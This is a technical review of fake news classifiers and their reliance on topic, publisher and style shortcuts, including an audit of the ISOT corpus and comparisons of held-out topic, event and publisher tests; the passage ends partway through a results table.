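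Del Vicario, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Polarization and Fake News*, tried to predict which subjects would attract fake news. They collected Facebook posts from 58 Italian newspapers and 17 pages known for hoaxes or unsupported stories, and called a person, place or concept "disputed" if both kinds of page mentioned it. Using features such as how widely the tone of the posts varied, they identified disputed subjects with 77% accuracy. The published recall figures imply that calling every subject undisputed would have been about 60% accurate. Adding these predictions to dozens of other features gave a fake news classifier with 91% accuracy. That supports using topic as a warning, but "disputed" is a weak basis for judging a story, because about half of the subjects in the newspapers also appeared on the hoax pages.

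Schwartz and Stanovsky defend such associations more generally. Texts leave most of their context unstated, so readers fall back on what is usually true. For example, someone asked who is president of the United States names the current one, although the answer would be different if the question were about 2019 or a television series. A model trained on a dataset with every such association removed would learn none of these defaults, and if no combination of words predicted the label, it would learn nothing.

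Gardner and colleagues take the opposite position on tasks meant to test language understanding. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label, so that with two labels

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every word $x_i$. By this standard even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They also show how easily a dataset breaks the rule. If its builders discard a share $r$ of the examples in which a word appears with one of the labels, the other label's share rises from one half to $1/(2-r)$. For $r = 0.2$ that is 56%, and collecting more data the same way leaves it at 56%. But Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" is helpful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Part of the dispute over topic is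 therefore about purpose. The same classifier can be a reasonable filter for one website this month and poor evidence that machines can recognize falsehood.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the two associations in "the pizza was amazing" deserve different treatment. Suppose reviewers in one dataset like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" is then informative about the label, but changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive. The label is invariant to that word. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" flips the label. In Eisenstein's toy model, the four combinations of food and opinion have these probabilities:

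| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

A classifier that calls every pizza review positive and every sushi review negative has an accuracy of $(1+\alpha)/2$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it gets 90% right. Tastes are much more likely to change than the meaning of "amazing", and if they change so that $\alpha$ becomes −0.4, the same rule gets 30% right.

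Word counts can't identify which associations are safe. Eisenstein shows that if negated and plain sentences are equally common, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label on average, although changing either one flips it. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes should matter. This is harder for fake news than for reviews, because changing the topic sometimes changes the label. Renaming the town in a fabricated story usually leaves it false, but changing what supposedly killed people may make it true, so a general rule such as "ignore the topic" can't cover both cases.

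What happened to the topic associations in real news resembles the change in $\alpha$. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted fake posts on Weibo in two periods:

| Name in the post | Fake, 2010–2017 | Fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 | 67% of 144 |
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 | 89% of 95 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 |
| Apple | 62% of 66 | 74% of 86 |

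Labeling every post about Trump as real would have been right 97% of the time in the earlier period and 33% in the later one. The association with Apple lasted, but nobody could have known in 2017 which associations would last.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to remove the effect of names. They trained a small model on the names alone, alongside a detector that received the whole text, and combined the two scores so that the small model would capture whatever could be predicted from the names. They discarded the small model before classifying new posts. Macro F1 on 2018 posts rose by 1 to 3 points for each of five detectors (from 0.760 to 0.771 for BERT). On the much longer articles of GossipCop, an English dataset, the gains were about 1 point or less. Some of the improvement may come from random deletion and masking during training. Names therefore explain only a modest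 part of these detectors' errors on later news, unless the method left much of the names' effect in place.

Wan and colleagues found larger effects when they deliberately changed the link between topic and label. On one dataset, Tianchi, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1%, worse than tossing a coin. On another, which contains true and false answers to factual questions, its accuracy rose from 48.9% to 71.1%. The change was more severe than most classifiers would encounter in practice, but the Trump figures show that reversals do occur.

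A topic prior also distributes mistakes unfairly, even when it is accurate on average. Li and colleagues tested four detectors on Weibo21. The detectors flagged 15% to 27% of the true disaster posts as fake, but only 6% to 9% of the true finance posts. They missed 14% to 19% of the fake finance posts and 4% to 7% of the fake disaster posts. A topic prior would produce this pattern. Because 76.1% of disaster posts are fake, "real" is the better guess only when a post's wording is more than three times as typical of real news as of fake news. Li and colleagues point out that flagging a genuine disaster report could delay people's response to the danger. They also found that entirely removing the link between topic and label weakened the connection between the text and its truth.

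On this evidence, topic is a reasonable way to choose which stories fact-checkers look at first, if the rates are recent, but it is poor grounds for calling a particular story fake. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting a model abstain when the text doesn't settle the answer. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence saying only that a film was, to the writer's "great surprise", different from what the writer expected, and it labelled the sentence "positive" with 99.99% confidence. A fake news classifier that can use only a story's subject also lacks the information to decide, and could pass the story to a person.

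## A deletion test on the ISOT corpus

The real and fake articles in the ISOT corpus differ in publisher, formatting and partly in subject, so a classifier trained on it can use many shortcuts. In September 2026 Verma audited the corpus with a deletion test, a test on new subjects and a test on another dataset. The deletion test produced a small drop in performance, which has several possible explanations. The other two tests help to distinguish between them.

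The ISOT corpus is named after the Information Security and Object Technology lab at the University of Victoria. As Haroon (2026) describes in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, the lab paired Reuters news with articles from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from many outlets, so the label records where an article came from. ISOT is also one of the corpora that failed the forty-word check.

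### Three leaks in the data

Each article has a subject field as well as a title and a text. The real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews". The fake ones have "News", "politics", "left-news", "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". Because no subject appears in both classes, a classifier that Verma trained on this field alone reached an F1 of 1.000. The blog post *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* reports the same score from a separate run on the same corpus, using the subject and date fields.

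The field produces this perfect score because the two halves of the corpus use different naming schemes. The largest real category is "politicsNews", with 11,272 articles, and the second-largest fake one is "politics", with 6,841. These are presumably the same subject. The different names are a good reason to discard the field, but the score doesn't show that the two classes cover different topics.

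The agency's name is another leak. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and "reuters" had the largest weight of any word in the blog post's text classifier. Duplicate articles are a third leak. Before cleaning, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set, so a model could classify them correctly by memorizing the training set.

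Verma measured the last two leaks with a logistic regression on TF-IDF values for single words and two-word phrases:

| Cleaning | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

Removing both costs only 1.2 points, so these leaks aren't the main reason for the high scores.

The corpus contains other traces of formatting. *Detecting Fake News Using Machine Learning* (Norman, 2023), a high school student's study of the same corpus, reports that quotation marks, apostrophes and dashes occur in the real articles but never in the fake ones. Removing these marks lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 99.97% to 97.89%. Whoever prepared the fake articles had probably stripped the marks out.

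### Deleting the thousand strongest words

The deletion test used the cleaned articles and the same logistic regression. Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights, whether they indicated "fake" or "real", then removed the top K words from the vocabulary, along with every two-word phrase that contained one of them.

| K | F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 | – |
| 10 | 0.9758 | 0.0056 |
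| 50 | 0.9662 | 0.0152 |
| 100 | 0.9600 | 0.0214 |
| 500 | 0.9383 | 0.0431 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 | 0.0551 |

The baseline for these scores should be 0.63, which a classifier would get by calling every article fake, since 46.1% of the cleaned articles are. The full model beats that by 0.35, and deleting 1,000 words removed about a sixth of the margin. However, the deletion also nearly quadrupled the model's distance from a perfect score, from 0.019 to 0.074.

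Removing the first ten words lowered F1 by about 0.0006 per word on average, and removing the last 500 lowered it by about 0.00002 per word. Some words clearly matter more than others, but no small group of them accounts for the model's performance. Verma gives no error bars for the curve. In cross-validation, this model's F1 varied by about 0.003 between folds, so we can be confident in the drop from removing a thousand words but not in the drop from removing the first ten.

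Verma lists the first twenty words deleted. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Kind | Words |
|---|---|
| Publisher style | said, video, image, featured, read, watch, getty, tuesday, wednesday, thursday, friday |
| Topical | obama, republican, minister |
| Unclear | washington, gop, america, hillary, just, like |

The publisher-style words come from the habits of two kinds of newsroom. "Said" and the weekdays are typical of newswire reports, while "featured image", "getty images" and "watch" are common on web pages with pictures and videos.

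Several of the unclear words could indicate either a subject or a way of writing about it. "Gop" and "republican" name the same party, so if they point to different labels, the model has learned who uses which name. "Hillary" is similar, since a newswire would usually write "Clinton". "Washington" may mean the government, or it may come from datelines. Verma joined the title to the text before stripping the dateline, so a rule that checked only the start of the combined text would have missed the dateline. "Just" and "like" suggest informal writing, which any outlet might adopt. Even if "washington", "gop", "america" and "hillary" are all counted as topical, the total is only seven of the twenty words.

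This mixture comes from ranking the words by weight. Ranking them by frequency would have produced a different list. In Norman's word clouds, for example, "Trump" and "said" are among the most prominent words for both fake and real news. Verma's twenty words include "said" but not "trump", presumably because "trump" does little to separate the classes. Verma's test can't show how much the classifier depends on topic, because most of the early deletions left the topic in place.

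#### Refitting and controls

Verma writes that the words were removed from the vocabulary "entirely" but doesn't say whether the model was retrained for each K. Software normally fixes the vocabulary before training, so Verma probably did retrain it. If not, a retrained model would very likely have scored at least 0.9263. Either way, the remaining words predict the label well.

The audit has no control that deletes random words. Verma did rerun the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.4974, but that checks whether the procedure leaks the answers, not how much harm a deletion does. Another experiment partly fills the gap by cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 terms to the 5,000 most frequent. F1 rose slightly, to 0.9835, so removing the rarest nine-tenths of the terms did no harm. The missing control would delete random words about as common as "said" and "video".

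Verma also appears to have ranked the words only once. Ranking them again after every round, as in unmasking, would probably have made the curve fall faster. A thousand words is also a small part of the vocabulary, since about 30,000 single words passed Verma's frequency limits.

Verma concludes that the shortcut "is not a token; it is a register", meaning an editorial style spread across many words. Other results support the idea that the clues are spread across many words. Nine versions of the features, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, all scored between 0.977 and 0.984. Training on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, already gave 0.933. Titles alone gave 0.9265, almost the same as full articles with the thousand strongest words removed. But none of these experiments shows that the remaining clues are stylistic, because clues from names, places and issues could also be spread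 across many words.

### Deleting words by frequency

No published study seems to have deleted the K most frequent words from a fake news corpus and measured how the score changes as K grows. The closest result on ISOT is a by-product of Verma's feature comparison. The standard version of the classifier leaves out a list of English stop words, and putting them back raised F1 from 0.9814 to 0.9828. Deleting the stop words therefore lowered F1 by 0.0014, less than deleting the ten strongest words did. Norman also tried removing stop words, and accuracy stayed above 99.5% for all three classifiers.

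Classifiers evidently don't need function words to score highly on ISOT. Style may still matter there, since "said", "featured" and the weekdays are not on an ordinary stop-word list. The result is even weaker evidence about the role of topic.

Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Bias in News*, came closer to the full design, but their classifiers predicted political orientation, not whether an article was fake. They used 1,555 articles from the BuzzFeed-checked corpus of Potthast and colleagues, with three publishers each from the left, the right and the mainstream. In each round, they tested on one publisher of each kind whose articles were not in the training set. They replaced the 500 most frequent words of general English with asterisks in both the training and the test texts. In a second version, they kept those words and masked all the others. The classifiers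 used sequences of five characters.

The best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.70 on the original texts, 0.66 with the frequent words masked and 0.57 with only the frequent words left. Most of the useful information was therefore in the less frequent words, which include the topical ones. "Hillary", "Donald" and "cnn" were among the strongest clues, but "cnn" was useless on test articles from other publishers. When Sánchez-Junquera and colleagues varied the number of masked words, performance declined clearly only beyond 5,000. They suggest that the masking had by then reached important topical words.

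How much style and topic each help a classifier depends on the task, even within this one corpus. When Potthast and colleagues used a classifier to separate hyperpartisan articles of both sides from mainstream ones, style features gave an accuracy of 0.75 and a bag of words 0.71. We therefore can't predict from the orientation result how deleting frequent words would affect a classifier that separates fake from real news.

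### New subjects and a changed class balance

Verma next split the corpus by its subject field. The real training articles came from "politicsNews", and the fake ones came from "News", "politics" and "left-news". The real test articles came from "worldnews", and the fake ones came from the three remaining subjects. In a separate test, Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones.

The tests covered three linear models and DistilBERT. The table compares DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the same articles, with the linear model that had done best on a random split, a passive-aggressive classifier. This type of classifier changes its weights only when it misclassifies a training example or nearly does.

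| Measure | Model | Random split | New subjects | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test articles that are fake | – | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| F1 | Linear | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| F1 | DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.2592 | 0.9922 |
| Prior-matched F1 | Linear | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Prior-matched F1 | DistilBERT | 0.9993 | 0.6886 | 0.9985 |
| Average precision | Linear | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
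| Average precision | DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.9999 |
| ROC-AUC | Linear | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9993 |
| ROC-AUC | DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.9654 | 1.0000 |

Both models did worse on every measure when tested on new subjects, and DistilBERT, which had beaten the linear model on the random split, now did worse than it. DistilBERT's validation F1 of 0.9995 did not reveal this drop because the validation articles came from the training subjects. Verma repeated the DistilBERT runs with five random seeds. Average precision on new subjects varied considerably (mean 0.861, standard deviation 0.057) but was below the linear model's in every run.

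#### How prior-matching works

The raw F1 scores aren't comparable, because the share of fake articles (the class prior) fell from 46.1% to 11.9%. Suppose a model flags a share $R$ of the fake articles (its recall) and a share $q$ of the real ones (its false positive rate), and a share $\pi$ of all articles is fake. For every fake article there are $(1-\pi)/\pi$ real ones, so the model produces $R$ correct flags, $1-R$ misses and $q(1-\pi)/\pi$ false alarms. The appendix of *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the resulting formula, which in this notation is

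$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{2R + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,q + (1-R)}.$$

When fake articles become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the articles flagged as fake, so F1 falls even if the model's error rates on real and fake articles stay the same.

Prior-matching removes this effect. Verma kept all of the roughly 1,300 fake test articles and randomly drew about 1,500 of the 9,700 real ones, so that 46.1% of the sample was fake again. The linear model's prior-matched F1, averaged over 20 such samples, was 0.9427. Verma attributes most of the fall from 0.9905 to 0.8067 to the changed class balance and a badly placed decision threshold.

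The formula allows a closer look. Verma's figures imply that the linear model's false positive rate rose from 0.6% on the random split to 5.5% on new subjects, while its recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%. Combining each pair of rates with each class balance gives four F1 scores:

| Recall and false positive rate | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| As on the random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| As on new subjects | 0.943 | 0.807 |

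The new class balance alone would have lowered F1 by less than 2 points, and the higher error rates alone by about 5. Together they lowered it by 18 points, because the model now flagged nearly ten times as large a share of the real articles as fake, and there were over seven real articles for every fake one. The test on later dates also shows that the balance matters little on its own, since only 11.3% of those articles were fake and F1 was still 0.977. So the changed balance made the damage look larger, but it would have done little harm to a model that still recognized real news.

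Verma treats the fall in average precision, 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT, as the real loss of discrimination. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each fake article's position when the articles are ranked by their "fake" score, so it doesn't depend on the decision threshold. But it does depend on the class balance. A random ranking scores about 0.46 when 46% of the articles are fake and about 0.12 when 12% are. For this reason, *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes corrected versions of F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

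ROC-AUC is the cleaner measure here because it compares one fake article with one real article at a time. The linear model misordered the pair about once in 2,000 comparisons on the random split. On new subjects, it misordered about one pair in 80, and DistilBERT misordered about one in 30. Discrimination did suffer, although both models still ranked most pairs correctly.

#### Style or subject?

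Verma warns that the subject field reflects topic, sub-publication and time of collection together, so the loss can't be attributed to topic alone. But a change in the articles' own publisher can't explain most of the new errors, because they were on real articles, which come from Reuters in both training and test. DistilBERT still caught 99.9% of the fake articles but flagged about 77% of the real articles about world news as fake, compared with almost none of the real articles on the random split.

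If the models had mainly recognized the Reuters house style, they should still have classified world news from Reuters as real. A model that had learned "real" as "Reuters on American politics" would label it fake. So would one that relied on the habits of a particular Reuters desk, which Verma's design can't rule out. Time of collection is a less likely explanation, because the models did so well on later articles. The training set in this test was about 60% fake, which may have pushed both models slightly towards "fake", but that is hardly enough to explain why they flagged three-quarters of the world news.

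Punctuation can't explain DistilBERT's errors either. DistilBERT could have used the marks that Norman found only in real articles, because Verma left punctuation in its input while removing most of it from the linear model's. But if those marks occur in all the real articles, as Norman reports, a model that relied on them would have recognized the world news as real too.

Verma's deletion curve supports the claim that the clues are spread over many words, and the twenty strongest words mostly reflect publisher style. But the errors on world news suggest that subject also contributes a good deal, especially for DistilBERT, which was not included in the deletion test. "Editorial style" is therefore too narrow a description of the clues. The results better fit Verma's broader statement that scores on ISOT measure how easily a model can separate sources and topics.

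### From ISOT to other corpora

For the last test, Verma trained each model on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested it on 1,267 fact-checked statements from LIAR, counting "pants on fire", "false" and "barely true" as fake and the three higher ratings as real. ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. Labeling every statement real would have given 56.35% accuracy, and no model exceeded that.

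Verma calls this test decisive. With 1,267 statements, the standard error of a chance-level ROC-AUC is about 0.016, so these scores are probably a little better than guessing, but they are far too low to be useful.

The LIAR test shows that an ISOT classifier cannot judge short political claims, but it is weaker evidence about what the classifier learned from news articles. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415. A statement has no headline, no sources and hardly any room for a contradiction like the one in the Eastmere story, so a model that used such cues in articles would find few of them in LIAR. Verma checked that every statement contains at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, but one familiar word gives a classifier little information. The paper acknowledges that the test changes both the source and the length of the texts, and proposes repeating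 it with full articles.

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, had already run a test of that kind in March. They trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on ISOT and on two other collections of articles, one from a Kaggle competition and the other FakeNewsNet:

| Test corpus | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Kaggle | 0.548 | 0.354 |
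| FakeNewsNet | 0.285 | 0.224 |

Short texts can't explain these failures. BERT must have given nearly all the articles in each corpus the same label. A model that gave every article one label would have macro F1 scores of 0.354 and 0.222 at BERT's accuracies of 0.548 and 0.285, and the reported scores are almost exactly the same. In FakeNewsNet that label was "fake", since about three-quarters of the articles there are real and BERT got most of them wrong. DistilBERT made the same kind of error on Reuters world news.

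Kishi and colleagues conclude that models trained on ISOT mainly learn to tell news sources apart. That is plausible, but the subject also changed between the datasets, because ISOT is mostly politics and FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment. The paper also reports only accuracy and F1, so the model may still have ranked fake articles above real ones more often than chance, as DistilBERT did on world news. Separating the effect of publisher from that of subject would require real test articles from new publishers on familiar subjects. ISOT can't provide these because all its real articles come from one publisher.

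## Testing on topics, events and publishers the model has not seen

A held-out topic test keeps one subject out of training and leaves every article intact. The test articles still contain the words for that subject, but the classifier never learned whether they go with "fake" or "real". Missing words can't explain a drop in accuracy, and a fact-checker would reach the same verdicts as before.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose half the articles are fake and a classifier has two clues. The subject points to the right label in 90% of the training articles and the writing style in 80%, independently of each other. The best way to combine them is

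$$z = 2.197\,t + 1.386\,s,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the subject suggests "fake" and −1 if it suggests "real", and $s$ does the same for style. The weights are the natural logarithms of 9 and 4, the odds that each clue is right. Because the subject has the larger weight, it decides every prediction.

| Test articles | What the subject suggests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same topics as in training | The right label in 90% of articles | 90% |
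| A new topic | Nothing ($t = 0$) | 80% |
| Familiar topics, link reversed | Always the wrong label | 0% |

On a new topic, the classifier in this example relies only on style. A score of 80% therefore measures how well style predicts the labels and isn't evidence that the classifier judges truth. Reversing the link between subject and label is a harsher test, because the subject then overrides style every time. The classifier can score 0% on that test even if it has learned other clues.

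Real topics also differ in difficulty and in their share of fake articles, as Verma's test on world news showed. The best control is therefore to test two classifiers on the same articles, one trained without the topic and the other on a training set of the same size that includes it.

### Every article that mentions Trump

In *The Language of Fake News: Opening the Black-Box of Deep Learning Based Detectors* (2018), O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues held out a single word. Their fake articles came from a Kaggle collection drawn from 244 blacklisted websites, and their real ones came from the Guardian and the New York Times. All the articles dated from the 30 days around the 2016 US election. After removing duplicates, dates, author names and phrases such as "Share on Facebook", they had 8,999 real and 7,401 fake articles.

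They trained a convolutional network with a window of three words. Its accuracy was 93.5% on 4,000 randomly chosen articles. They then moved all 4,416 articles containing "Trump" out of the training set, trained the network again and tested it on those articles. Its accuracy averaged 87.7% over five training runs, which varied by about one percentage point. The two training sets were nearly the same size, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

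O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the gap of about six points, which nearly doubled the error rate, that the network had overfitted to the topics in its training data. But the network still got seven out of eight articles right on a topic it had not seen, which they take as evidence that fake news has distinctive language that tends to exaggerate.

The evidence for a topic bias is reasonable, although the two scores come from different test articles and the paper doesn't give the share of fake articles among those about Trump. The evidence for a language of fake news is weaker because the publishers were the same in training and test. Every real article came from one of two newspapers, so a network that recognized their house styles would have done well on any subject. The words that O'Brien and colleagues list as useful for spotting real news include "sombre", a British spelling, and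 "inquest", both of which would fit the Guardian. The fake list includes "prophecy", "missiles" and "imperialist", which relate more to subject than to exaggeration.

The topic was also not entirely new to the network, because articles about Hillary Clinton or WikiLeaks that never mentioned Trump stayed in the training set. O'Brien and colleagues note that "Hillary" and "Wikileaks" were more common in the fake news. The network could have used those associations on the Trump articles, so the drop on an entirely unfamiliar topic may be larger than six points.

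### Separating the events

Social media corpora can be divided more cleanly because their builders collected the posts event by event. Wu and Hooi used such divisions to test eight rumor detectors on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Four were transformers that classify the text, and the other four also used how a post spread. The posts were split roughly equally among four labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumor), so guessing would score about 25%.

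The largest event in Twitter15, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 tweets. All are labeled "true", and 78 contain "paul walker". A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and others in the test set. Some tweets in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are also word-for-word copies of each other. Wu and Hooi compared random splits with splits that kept all tweets about an event in the same set. The table gives the best accuracy among the eight detectors, in percent. The best detector may differ between the two columns.

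| Dataset | Events | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 298 | 89.2 | 42.8 |
| Twitter16 | 182 | 90.2 | 44.3 |
| PHEME | 9 | 69.2 | 43.4 |

About half of the accuracy on the first two datasets, both flagged by the forty-word check, depended on having seen other posts about the same event. The detectors were therefore benefiting from event-specific clues. This result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keywords and how much from copied tweets, since separating the events removes both.

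Accuracy on PHEME started lower and fell less. Wu and Hooi point out that PHEME labels each post separately, which weakens the link between an event's name and the verdict. But accuracy still fell by 26 points, so labeling posts individually doesn't remove the problem. The estimate for PHEME is also less certain, because nearly all the posts come from five of its nine events, so a test set can cover only a few of them.

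Separating the events left other shortcuts in place. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on two numbers: how many comments and reposts a tweet received, and over how long a period. With events separated, it reached 55.6% on Twitter16, well above all eight detectors, and 44.2% on Twitter15. Both datasets combine tweets from several earlier collections, and in Twitter16 some collections supplied only one label. All the tweets from one collection were labelled "true" and had spread quickly. The two numbers therefore help identify which collection a tweet came from. On PHEME, which has a single source, the random forest scored 26.9%, about the same as guessing.

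Wu and Hooi's own detector improves on the others by combining each post with its author's other posts. When training and test posts came from different events, its best versions reached 61.8% on Twitter15, 64.9% on Twitter16 and 46.3% on PHEME. They attribute the gain to learning the author's style and credibility. However, they found that most accounts in Twitter15 post almost entirely under one label, and the same account can appear in both the training and test sets even when the events don't overlap. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognizing accounts, which would help with known accounts but not new ones.

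### Reversing the link between topic and label

Wan and colleagues took the harsher approach in *Truth over Tricks*. They used an existing classifier to sort texts into eight topics, then put sports, the arts, business and health in one group and lifestyle, science, politics and crime in the other. In the training set, all the texts in one group were real and all those in the other were fake, and the test set reversed this. The control was trained on a random sample but scored on the same test texts, so the difficulty of those texts can't explain a difference in score.

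DeBERTa's largest drop was on Tianchi, where it went from 46 correct answers out of 57 to 20, too large a drop to be chance. Most of the other results are less certain, because the topic test sets contained only 11 to 77 texts. On Twitter16, for example, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 52.6%, a difference of five tweets. Wan and colleagues also report the best of five runs in each case, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

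The two increases are no more reliable. On Celebrity, a collection of entertainment news, DeBERTa got three more articles right out of 19. On Streaming-Misinfo, the set of true and false answers to factual questions, the increase was ten more correct answers out of 45. That probably reflects an unstable model more than any benefit from reversing the topics, since topic barely differs between the classes there and detectors did little better than guessing in ordinary tests too.

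With or without the reversal, DeBERTa correctly classified all 16 test tweets in AntiVax, a vaccine dataset, and 76 of 77 articles in one of the Kaggle collections. It must have had other clues that outweighed the topic. Those clues need not concern truth, since the model could have recognized the publishers, which the reversal did not change.

The same procedure with other features puts topic in perspective. Averaging DeBERTa's published accuracies over the datasets gives these figures:

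| Feature reversed | Control | Reversed | Datasets where accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 82.0% | 72.9% | 12 of 16 |
| Style (subjective or neutral) | 82.2% | 72.9% | 8 of 16 |
| Sentiment | 81.3% | 57.4% | 13 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 80.8% | 54.2% | 14 of 16 |

The sentiment row leaves out one dataset with nine test items, where even the control model got none right. Reversing the sentiment or the perplexity lowered DeBERTa's score by 24 to 27 points on average, while reversing the topic lowered it by 9. Testing only for topic would therefore miss a good part of this model's dependence on shortcuts.

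Topic may still be an important shortcut in general. For BERT, the same calculation gives a drop of 23 points when the topic is reversed. The two groups of topics were also very broad, so the test could easily miss reliance on narrower subjects, such as one politician or one disease. The features probably overlap as well. Crime stories tend to sound negative, and unusual names make a text harder to predict, so reversing sentiment or perplexity may partly reverse the topic too.

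### Holding out the publishers

O'Brien and colleagues' network could have relied on two newspapers' house styles, and the only way to find out is to test on other publishers. Zhou and colleagues did this with the 2018 edition of NELA, which is labeled by publisher. They balanced the classes, so guessing would score 50%. In a random split, RoBERTa reached 96.9% from titles and articles together. It averaged 80.4% over five splits in which no site appeared in both training and test. The best of these splits gave over 90% and the worst under 60%, so using only one could have led to a very different conclusion.

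Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that the labels no longer indicated reliability, and went back to a random split of the articles. The only way to predict these labels is to recognize the site. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, two points less than with the real labels. A logistic regression that used only titles reached 66.3%, compared with 77.5% on the real labels.

Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the models memorize the sites instead of doing the real task. The experiment shows only that RoBERTa can score 95% by memorizing, but the drop on unseen sites makes it likely that the model often memorizes when the labels are real too. Recognizing a site may also involve its topics, since a site with mostly vaccine articles is easy to identify by subject.

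Accuracy on an unseen site also depended on how closely the site resembled those in training. Zhou and colleagues divided each site's distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. This ratio was about twice as large for the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best as for the ten it classified worst. But they measured these distances in RoBERTa's internal representation, which training arranges to separate the labels. A site that the model classifies correctly will almost automatically lie closer to others with its label, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same tests, words about sport were common in the titles of articles that the model classified correctly, and words about politics were common in the titles of those it misclassified.

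#### Deleting the outlets' names first

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, removed 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites, such as "Daily Dot", before training and testing five published classifiers. One of the three classifiers that used only the text relies on the most frequent words and two-word phrases. On NELA-GT, the same 2018 collection, its ROC-AUC was 0.97 with a random split and 0.72 on unseen sites.

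Deleting the names had not removed all traces of the publisher. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the classifier may have learned habits such as the New York Times's use of "Mr." before a president's name. A deletion test with the same list of names could therefore have shown only a small drop in performance, wrongly suggesting that the classifier did not rely on the publisher.

A classifier based on style and psychological vocabulary instead of individual words lost less, falling from 0.80 to 0.73. It was tested on a different dataset, of articles about Trump and Clinton in 2016, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. The two classifiers scored almost the same on unseen sites. The word-based classifier's vocabulary seems to have helped mostly by identifying particular sites.

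The small number of publishers limits what such a test can show. NELA-GT has 130 sites with usable labels, of which 38 are fake. Each test set contained a tenth of the sites, including about four fake ones. Bozarth and Budak repeated the sampling ten times, which helps, but every sample drew on the same 38 fake sites.

#### Same election, different collection

*Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2022) comes closest to testing ISOT-trained models on new publishers but familiar subjects. Hoy and Koulouri chose four collections of political news from around the 2016 election, including ISOT, to keep topic and period roughly the same. They trained 30 classifiers on each collection and tested them on the other three. The classifiers trained on ISOT averaged 95% accuracy on ISOT and 52% on the other collections.

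The second figure is probably too low, because one of the collections appears to have its labels reversed. Classifiers trained on it averaged 36% on the others, well below guessing, and their strongest "fake" words included "Mr" and "Ms", which are typical of the New York Times. If the labels are reversed, correct answers on that collection were counted as errors, which would lower the ISOT average too. The mistake could also affect Hoy and Koulouri's conclusion that stylistic features carry over better than words. Part of their evidence is that classifiers using those features lost less accuracy in tests involving this collection, but if its labels are reversed, higher scores in those tests mean worse predictions.

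#### Six ways to divide four million articles

The largest comparison is by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*. They cleaned and relabeled the NELA collections from 2017 to 2022, leaving 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, and masked the publishers' references to themselves. They then trained DeBERTa on different parts of the data, keeping most of its weights fixed. Because the share of unreliable articles varied between tests, they scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

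$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct predictions for each class and $FP$ and $FN$ the two kinds of error. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Held out of training | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
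| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Smallest publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
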